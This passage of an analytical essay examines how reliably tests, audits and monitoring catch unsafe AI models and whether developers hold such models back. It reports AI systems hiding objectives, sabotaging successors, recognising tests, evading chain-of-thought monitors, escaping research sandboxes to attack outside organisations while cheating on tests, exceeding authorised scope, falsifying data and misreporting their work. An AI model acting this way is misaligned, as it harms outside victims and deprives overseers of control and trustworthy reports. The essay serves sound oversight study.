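Developers also hope that weaker versions of a dangerous ability will appear first and serve as a warning. But the dangerous version may follow before the next test, or one improvement in training may produce both at once. A final test before release could still prevent misuse, but it might come too late for a misaligned system, which could do serious damage during training or internal use.

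### How much a passed test should reassure

Barnett and Thiergart are right that passing a test doesn't prove safety, but it can still be good evidence. Suppose 20% of new systems are unsafe, and a set of tests flags 90% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the safe ones. Of 100 systems, 2 unsafe and 72 safe ones pass. The chance that a system is unsafe after passing is

2 / (2 + 72) ≈ 2.7%

Passing the tests reduces the chance that a system is unsafe from 20% to 2.7%. But if ten teams each deploy a system that has passed, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one system is unsafe is 1 − 0.973¹⁰, or about 24%.

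The answer depends on how common unsafe systems are and on how many of them the tests catch. In every row below, the tests still flag 10% of safe systems.

| Unsafe before testing | Unsafe systems that tests catch | Chance that a system is unsafe after passing | Chance of at least one unsafe system among ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 20% | 90% | 2.7% | 24% |
| 20% | 50% | 12% | 73% |
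| 80% | 90% | 31% | 97% |

Two people can therefore accept the same test results and still disagree about whether to deploy. Somebody who thinks most powerful systems will be unsafe by default, as many at MIRI do, would still put the risk at 31% after tests that lead a more optimistic developer to put it at 2.7%.

Adding more tests helps only if they fail in different ways. A second, independent set with the same error rates would cut the 2.7% to about 0.3%, but a set that missed exactly the same unsafe systems as the first would hardly reduce the risk. Tests written by one small team that shares a view of what could go wrong are more likely to miss the same problems.

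Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that it won't happen in any of 500 test runs. If a company runs the model a million times a day, the fault would occur about 1,000 times a day.

### When any one team can act

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem that arises even if every team has good intentions. When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement of whether it would do good, the step happens more often than it should, because it only takes one person who is too optimistic about the results.

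For example, suppose releasing a certain kind of system would do one unit of harm, and each team's estimate of the effect has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single team has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that release would do good. If five teams judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58%, and with ten teams it is 82%. If at least three of five teams had to agree before release, the chance of a mistaken release would be 3%.

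Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. A team that is alone in believing its system is safe has the same reason to doubt itself, but only if it knows what the others believe.

Secrecy can hide that information. Suppose four teams test the same design with the tests described above, and their errors are independent. If three teams flag the design and one passes it, the chance that it is unsafe is about 95%. But if the three teams that flagged it keep their results secret, the team that passed it still thinks the risk is 2.7%. Teams could avoid this by sharing warnings about unsafe designs while keeping the designs secret, although a warning can reveal what a team has been working on.

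*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support a general rule of deferring to others, and points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede this. Science and politics have often gained from people who ignored the majority. But when those people were wrong, society could usually correct their mistakes, which would be impossible if a mistake killed everyone. So the objection is much stronger against a rule for ordinary research than against one for releasing a system that might cause a permanent catastrophe.

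### Auditing a model with a planted fault

Nobody knows what share of unsafe systems today's tests would catch. To measure it, researchers need systems they know to be unsafe, so they sometimes build one on purpose and ask others to find the fault.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective. Reward models, which predict people's preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback, make mistakes. The researchers gave the language model invented documents about such mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited mistakes it had only read about. It had learned the general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly.

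Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. The three teams that found the objective had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke strange behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that people can often recognise.

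Four teams are too few to prove that access made the difference. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance it would be the team with the least access. Still, the result is encouraging for a private project, whose staff have the weights and training data. It is less encouraging for Kokotajlo's proposal to let 10,000 outside researchers query unreleased models, because most of them would have the same limited access as the team that failed.

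A planted fault is also probably easier to find than a natural one. Auditors in such an experiment have good reason to expect a fault, and the training data contained documents that pointed to the objective. If a goal emerged by accident during ordinary training, the data might contain no such documents.

A team that finds a fault still has to remove it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o4-mini model to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. They then trained it to reason about written rules against deception before acting. The second round of training mostly suppressed the goal, but further testing still found cases in which the model broke the rules to pursue it.

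Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that such training may stop a model from scheming or teach it to hide its scheming better, and that the two outcomes can look identical in tests. The difference matters if a team retrains every flagged system until it passes. In the first example, the tests flag 18 unsafe and 8 safe systems out of 100. If retraining fixes half of the 18 and only teaches the other half to pass, all 100 systems eventually pass, but 11 of them are unsafe. The share of passing systems that are unsafe therefore rises from 2.7% to 11%.

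### Models that recognise tests

Any of these results can be misleading if a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this detection "evaluation awareness", and the 2025 study measured it by counting how often models' written reasoning included the possibility that they were in a test.

The study's main experiment used 26 tests of covert actions, such as lying, sabotage and deliberate underperformance. Training models on the rules against deception reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But after training, the models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, with the rate rising from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini. The researchers changed what o3 believed about being tested and confirmed that it was less likely to take covert actions when it believed it was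 in a test, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* gives the same warning and adds that rare but serious failures remained.

The rate also rose without safety training, from 2.0% to 20.6%, in a separate OpenAI training run that aimed only at greater capability. A team that improves its model's reasoning may therefore weaken its own tests without intending to.

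Models mentioned being evaluated more often in the 2026 tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that during three days of pre-release testing by Apollo Research, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%. The 2025 tests were different, so these figures don't show exactly how fast awareness has grown, but the comparison with GPT-5.5 shows a clear increase.

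Astra also behaved much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra's awareness of being tested was so high and Apollo had so little time to test it.

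Models may also recognise tests without saying so. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) directly asked 12 models whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests (413 records) or from real use (333). Each model's score was how often it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from each of the three companies with closed models, the newest scored highest.

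These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) counted unprompted remarks instead. On a test of honesty, each of six smaller open-weight models showed no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of its outputs and clear signs in at most 0.2%. The two results are compatible, because a model can recognise a test and have no reason to mention it. Li and colleagues also note that their own method relies on models answering honestly, which nobody has tested.

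A model that scores 0.89 still makes many mistakes about whether it is being tested. Because of this uncertainty, a misaligned model might have to behave well in much of its real work too. But if it were waiting for one valuable opportunity to misbehave, it could behave well whenever it was unsure and lose little by waiting.

Teams can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and simulated how Astra would have handled them. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, far less than in Apollo's tests but more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8%. When a model was shown a real record and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. A small private team with few users has less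 material for such tests, so secrecy can make its tests less realistic as well as preventing outside criticism.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers can also monitor a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts or answers. If a model writes that it is going to cheat, a monitor can catch it even if the final answer looks fine. This method has been useful, but it works only as long as the reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

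OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform in tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

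OpenAI emphasised that most of this evidence came from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors. It still judged Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and released it. A model can be better behaved even if it is harder to monitor, but its better behaviour is then harder to prove.

For example, in the simulation of staff coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for seriously misaligned behaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. The fall was 57% among tasks in which neither model showed awareness of being tested, so stated awareness doesn't explain it. But OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour by judging the models' chains of thought, and Astra's reveal less, so some misaligned behaviour could have gone undetected. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because many of the flagged actions would have been visible without the reasoning, but the figures can't show how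 much of the fall is a real improvement.

OpenAI wrote that it would not let monitoring get worse beyond an unspecified limit unless it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It also said that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought, such as monitoring a model's internal activity. Interpretability tools of this kind helped find the planted objective in Anthropic's audit, but nobody has shown that they can reliably find an unplanted one in a frontier model.

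### How long recognition took in 2026

Three incidents in 2026 give some evidence of how quickly developers recognise real misbehaviour. In the best-documented one, the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff noticed early signs, but Hugging Face recognised the attack first.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, while trying to cheat on a security test. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, and disclosed it on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

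On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised that they might be investigating the same incident. This was nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had much earlier warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages through a shared service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in the same kind of security test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of the shared service. They took it offline and made repairs, and security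 testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face.

The managers responsible for responding to incidents didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The company acknowledged that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. The monitoring tools detected unsafe behaviour, but people misjudged what it meant.

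A team can stop an unsafe system only if several steps succeed. If its tools have a 90% chance of raising an alert, staff have a 70% chance of understanding it, and managers have an 80% chance of hearing about it and acting, the team stops the system only about half the time. A small closed team might be better at passing on warnings because its members all know each other, but it might have nobody on call at night who can tell an ordinary fault from a dangerous one.

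OpenAI says its newer chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents described much of their cheating openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made this judgement after it knew what to look for, and Astra's reasoning is less revealing.

The other two incidents seem to have gone unrecognised or undisclosed for longer. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents probed a web portal of Medicare, an American public health insurance programme, but OpenAI didn't learn of this until August, at least six weeks later. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, at least three months earlier. Anthropic may have noticed the breaches before disclosing them, so this interval is an upper limit on how long it took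 to notice.

All three incidents involved systems that were in training, under test or otherwise under a developer's control, and at least two harmed outside organisations. The incidents also left traces on other people's computers, so outsiders had a chance to notice them. A fault that affected only a private team's own research, such as a model subtly sabotaging safety experiments, would have no outside victim to report it.

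### Faults that tests did find

Tests before release have also caught serious faults. In a simulation of staff coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra sometimes used credentials without permission, weakened a safeguard to finish a job, or gave an automated helper more access than it needed. About 0.06% of tasks raised serious flags. OpenAI could find such rare behaviour because it had tens of thousands of realistic tasks to test Astra on.

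The UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, found a worse problem when it put Astra in simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. No real systems were at risk, but in 60 of 499 runs (12%) the model attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by trying to get malicious code into a simulated open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs.

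The institute couldn't tell how much Astra's suspicion that the environment was fake had influenced its behavior. If the model attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But the institute noted that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions. A model can look safer when it knows it is being tested, but it can also become more dangerous when it mistakes a real environment for a test.

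After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI designed its own test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and Astra did so in none. The institute's test found the behaviour in about one in eight Astra runs. Both results can be correct because the tests used different situations, but a developer that had run only its own test might have concluded that the problem was solved.

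Later that month, news reports said that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, after internal tests found that it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Astra's perfect score had seemed to rule out the same general kind of fault in the earlier model.

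## Whether organisations hold back systems they judge unsafe

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which kept the model from customers, but a developer that cancels a release can still run the model itself. It can give the model to all its staff, restrict it to a few testers, store the weights without running them, or delete them. Cancelling a release stops customers from misusing the model and rivals from training on its answers. If staff keep using it, the model could still escape from a test environment, sabotage research, or give its owners a secret advantage. Somebody could also steal the weights unless the developer deletes them.

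### How internal use can go wrong

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. The few documented cases involve long delays. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. OpenAI also finished Voice Engine, which imitates human voices, in late 2022 but kept it in-house until early 2024.

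An internal system may have weaker safeguards than the version customers get. Developers often experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Safeguards can make a model less capable, which gives researchers a reason to do without them. A fault that only employees see also does less damage to a company's reputation. An internal system may also have more power than a released one. It might read the company's secret code, use its computing clusters, or change the software that trains and monitors the next model. Stix and colleagues admit that much of this is speculation, because companies disclose little about their internal systems.

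A major worry is that a system with a hidden fault will help to build its successors. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways such a system could pass the fault on. It could write training data that teaches the next model a dangerous goal, falsify the results of a safety experiment, or fail to report harmful answers when grading another model's behaviour. The new model would then do the same research job with the same fault.

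Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of developing a fault of its own, and a faulty model has an 80% chance of passing its fault to its successor. The first model has a 5% chance of being faulty, the fifth about 16%, and much later models about 21%. If people built every model without help from the previous one, the chance would stay at 5%. If careful review of the AI's work cut the chance of passing on a fault from 80% to 20%, the long-run figure would be about 6%. Cancelling a faulty model's public release doesn't change any of these figures if the model is still used to build the next one.

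The other danger is that a company or its AI system could gain power unseen. People outside the companies follow AI progress mainly through released models. If a company's internal AI greatly sped up its research, the company could get far ahead before the government or the public noticed. Stix and colleagues, like Kokotajlo, fear that whoever controlled the system could undermine democratic institutions. A misaligned system could also gather computing power and permissions for itself. Limiting access to a few executives would reduce the number of people who could misuse the system, but it would leave fewer people to object if those executives misused it.

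A company may also keep its best system private to gain an advantage over competitors. Once AI can do a researcher's job, using it to build better AI may be worth more than selling access to it, and selling access would let competitors use it too. An unreleased system is therefore weak evidence of caution unless the company gave something up by not releasing it.

### Two models Anthropic kept from the public

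An Anthropic employee has said that the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022", six months before ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic held back the model, the first version of Claude, because its leaders worried that releasing it could set off a race, not because they had found a dangerous fault in it. The company used the model for safety research and lost the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

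This is the best example of voluntary restraint by a leading AI company, because it was expensive and no accident or public complaint had forced Anthropic to act. But it delayed the race by about six months at most, since OpenAI then released a similar product. Anthropic also kept using the model throughout.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. It gave up the revenue from selling its strongest model to everyone, though it also gained publicity and closer relationships with large customers. Its own staff had been using an early version. According to the model's system card, Anthropic reviewed that version's alignment for 24 hours before making it widely available inside the company. It had not done such a review for earlier models, but a day is very little time to look for a fault that a model may be hiding.

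The limited release was useful if the chosen organisations could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. About five months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. OpenAI did restrict the model's help with hacking.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August. It said it would hold back development until it had suitable safeguards, as its safety policy required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. But OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

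OpenAI then announced another pause because of the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release while it improved the isolation of its research environments and extended its monitoring. In September, after an agent in training reached the internet through a configuration error, OpenAI stopped most work with its most capable models, including internal work in which the models used tools. The September pause restricted internal use as well as training more clearly than any of the other measures.

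| What OpenAI held back in 2026 | When it ended |
|---|---|
| Parts of Astra's development, from 7 August | Astra's release on 3 September |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, from 20 September | 1 October |

The pauses were expensive, though the total cost is hard to estimate. OpenAI said the August security work came at "great cost". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimated that the computing power used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, excluding the cost of delaying Astra. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. In September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it was still holding back some smaller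 experimental runs.

Despite the August improvements, the agent in training got onto the internet and used a public chatbot just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half more hours to stop the run. So even a company that wants to stop a system immediately may need hours to do it.

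During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also said that agents could not trivially use any of the escape routes while hiding from its monitors. The company announced on 23 October, more than three weeks after the restart, that training had resumed.

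In August, Anthropic said its safety guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August it disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Some of these measures may already have been under way when it made the earlier statement. Anthropic's models had breached outside organisations during evaluations, so halting the evaluations addressed the problem directly. Anthropic still released a new Claude Opus model in September.

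### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, but shelved the release over safety concerns. The company's tests found that the model sometimes continued with a task when it should have asked for permission, or tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. It also misreported what it had done more often than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

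OpenAI cancelled the launch shortly before its developer conference, when a new flagship model would have drawn a lot of attention. This is good evidence that its safety staff can influence a product decision. But a model that misleads its users and ignores the limits of a task is also a bad product, so a harder test would be a model that customers loved and that was dangerous only in rare cases.

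OpenAI still expected to put GPT-6.1 Astra's base through more reinforcement learning and use it to create later GPT-6 models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). The September training pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said OpenAI had a particularly high bar for models it released to users, which implies a lower bar for internal ones. OpenAI does not seem to have disclosed whether its researchers kept using GPT-6.1 Astra in their own work.

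Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In the system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledged that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because of inaccurate reports, yet it released GPT-6.2 with a related fault. GPT-6.2 may still be much more honest than GPT-6.1, and failing to mention an obstacle is less serious than lying about an action. But GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. The blogger argues that scores similar to GPT-6 Astra's are a bad sign under these conditions, because tests become more misleading as models improve.

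GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, a model with this rating would help each researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI evaluated the model's behaviour before expanding its internal use in Codex, and created Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them. A year and a half earlier, Stix and colleagues had recommended checks before internal use. The system card also describes their main fear, a model that corrupts research through changes that look like ordinary work. thezvi welcomed the safeguards but did not expect them to be enough if a model were seriously dangerous.

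### Releases that went ahead

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong. OpenAI relied instead on good results from its standard tests and a small trial in which users seemed to like the update. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

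OpenAI's managers had to choose between a few experts' unmeasured concerns about the update and measurements that favoured releasing it. The company admitted that releasing it was the wrong decision, and said it would in future let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even without numbers to support them. OpenAI did not break a promise, because nobody there had formally judged the update unsafe. But the unease of a few experts is often the only warning a team gets about a new kind of fault.

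OpenAI corrected this mistake quickly because it was public and millions of users exposed the fault within days. A private team would not have had those users, but it also would not have had the user ratings that made the update look attractive.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, skipped a safety review altogether for an earlier release. In late 2022 it tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. The two companies had set up a Deployment Safety Board to approve such releases, but Microsoft didn't wait for its approval. Kokotajlo described this to the New York Times in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. Some users in India had complained that the chatbot was hostile. When Microsoft launched it more widely in February 2023, the chatbot insulted and threatened people, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

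OpenAI had not made this decision itself. A private team that shares its models with an investor or a computing supplier may face the same problem. It could be willing to hold back a system but find that someone else has already put it to use.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted AI systems into safety levels and set out the precautions each level required. Anthropic said it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its precautions could handle, and resume once the precautions caught up. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. In 2024 Anthropic added that it might also lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, but that it would say so publicly and press the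 US government to regulate.

Anthropic can also change the requirements it sets for its own releases. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, it narrowed those rules so that they no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model. Such theft is very hard to prevent, so the change may have been reasonable. But a promise to pause until safeguards are adequate is much weaker if the company can redefine "adequate" just before a launch.

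In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its policy. Version 3.0 relies on published safety plans and regular risk reports, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to stop alone while others advanced rapidly. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models.

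Whether this argument works depends on how much a careful company improves its rivals' behaviour. Suppose its system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a reckless rival's has a 15% chance, independently. If both continue, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.85, or about 19%. If the careful company stops, only the rival's 15% remains. Pausing would increase the total risk only if losing the careful company's research and influence raised the rival's risk above 19%. Anthropic's reasoning therefore holds only if its presence reduces the danger from others by almost as much as its own system adds. Its presence may do this if rivals copy its safety methods, but it might also make them hurry.

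Chris Painter of METR told TIME that if there were no fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. It is also easier for an employee who thinks a system is unsafe to point to a broken rule than to object to a risk report that concludes the benefits are worth it. On the other hand, a promise that a company expects to break isn't much use, and Anthropic was at least open about the change before a crisis forced it to decide whether to keep its promise.

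The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area. For "Critical" capability it also requires them during development, which is why OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he appoints decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision.

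OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer.

The exception is easier to defend for misuse than for accidents. If criminals can already use one powerful hacking model, a second may not help them much more. But a second misaligned system adds a new risk of disaster, however many such systems others have released. The exception could also weaken every company's safeguards. If each may move part of the way towards the least careful one, a single reckless release could lead a second company to lower its standard, and a third could then use that weaker standard to justify lowering its own.

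OpenAI made a much bigger promise in its 2018 charter. It said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Stix and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that some chief executives already expected AGI on a similar timescale. Anthropic's Amodei, for example, thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic remained competitors. OpenAI can say that the charter requires case-by-case agreements, or that it doubts its rivals' forecasts. A company seems unlikely to decide that its main competitor is both ahead and trustworthy enough to help.

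### The pressures on a private team

A team without products has no customers to complain when it withdraws a model, no announcement promised for a conference, and no user ratings that reward flattery. These pressures mattered in several of the cases above, and Safe Superintelligence Inc. set out to avoid them.

Investors expect a return eventually, whether or not there is a launch date. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Having already cancelled one flagship release, OpenAI would have found it harder to cancel another that month, though the timing doesn't prove that money influenced the safety decision. A private team that must raise money every year or two also has deadlines, even if they are never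 made public.

Competition also affects a team that sells nothing. In any month that the team holds back a useful research system, a less careful rival could overtake it.

The team may also trust itself too much. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Jacob Coxon's warning as Coxon left the company. According to Axios, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also believed Anthropic was trying its best. People can sincerely hold all these views and keep building more powerful systems if they think their absence would make things worse. A small team whose members joined because they share this belief would have few sceptics to challenge it.

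A safety-minded private team may be more tempted than a commercial company to keep using a system it has doubts about. Its main reason for building capable AI is to use it for alignment research, so giving up the system would stop the work that justified the project. The team would have to judge whether the system was safe enough to help with safety research, perhaps using evidence that the system had helped produce. Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to rely on AI to assess such evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. They also want people to understand the safety-critical details of how each model was trained and tested before AI takes over most of the research. They set that point at when losing the agents would reduce a laboratory's productivity more than laying off half its researchers and engineers. A team past that point would find it very hard to switch its agents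 off.

### Decisions the public never sees

Some decisions to hold back a system probably never become public. A laboratory might notice something worrying in a small model, abandon the method and tell nobody, because an announcement would help rivals or frighten investors. Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude became public only after the company had released the model. A strictly private team could hold back several dangerous systems without getting any credit for it.

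The record may leave out even more failures, because companies have more reason to publicise their caution than to reveal that staff kept using a system after somebody called it unsafe. Suppose companies held back a dangerous system 10 times and used one anyway 30 times. If they disclosed 8 of the 10 cases of restraint but only 3 of the 30 failures, outsiders would see restraint in 8 of 11 cases, or 73%, when the true share was 25%. The record could instead overrepresent failures if they usually harmed outsiders who reported them, as Hugging Face did.

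Several of the visible cases were also not entirely voluntary. OpenAI paused training in August after the attack on Hugging Face had become public, and it would have faced questions from the government, customers and its own staff if it had carried on without changes. A secret project would not face those questions if its system misbehaved only on the project's own computers.

The companies have also never shown that they can hold a system back for as long as careful private research may require. Yudkowsky thought that a team with its first AGI would need at least a year before it could trust the system with an important task. OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks, and it had a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra within two months. Anthropic kept the first Claude from the public for most of a year, but that model was a chatbot about as capable as the original ChatGPT, and Anthropic's researchers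 were free to use it.

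## Whether outsiders can check a project that keeps its secrets

Defenders of private research worry about leaks, while critics worry that a few insiders will trust an unsafe system with nobody to correct them. An arrangement that addressed both concerns would let an independent reviewer examine the project without spreading its methods. Five kinds of check are in use or under discussion.

| Kind of check | What the checker sees | What could leak | What the checker can stop |
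|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | The model's answers | Skills that a rival could copy from the answers | Nothing, unless the developer has agreed to wait for the results |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, data and staff, within agreed limits | Methods and plans | Nothing directly, but they can publish a warning |
| Confidential reports to government | What the developer writes | Whatever is in the reports, if officials lose them | Depends on the law |
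| A published safety case with details removed | The argument and some of the evidence | Hints about capability and timing | Nothing, though readers can object |
| Protected whistleblowing | What one employee knows | Anything from a single fact to a whole method | Nothing directly, but it may start an investigation |

The main power outside checkers have is to warn others about a danger, so limits on what they may publish matter about as much as limits on what they may see.

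### Testing a model without revealing the answers

Outside testers sometimes have secrets too. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they need questions with correct answers, but publishing those answers would help people who want to make one. *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes a way to publish such a test while keeping the answers hidden.

The method uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, but nobody can practically recover the text from its hash. Websites store passwords this way so they can check them without keeping readable copies.

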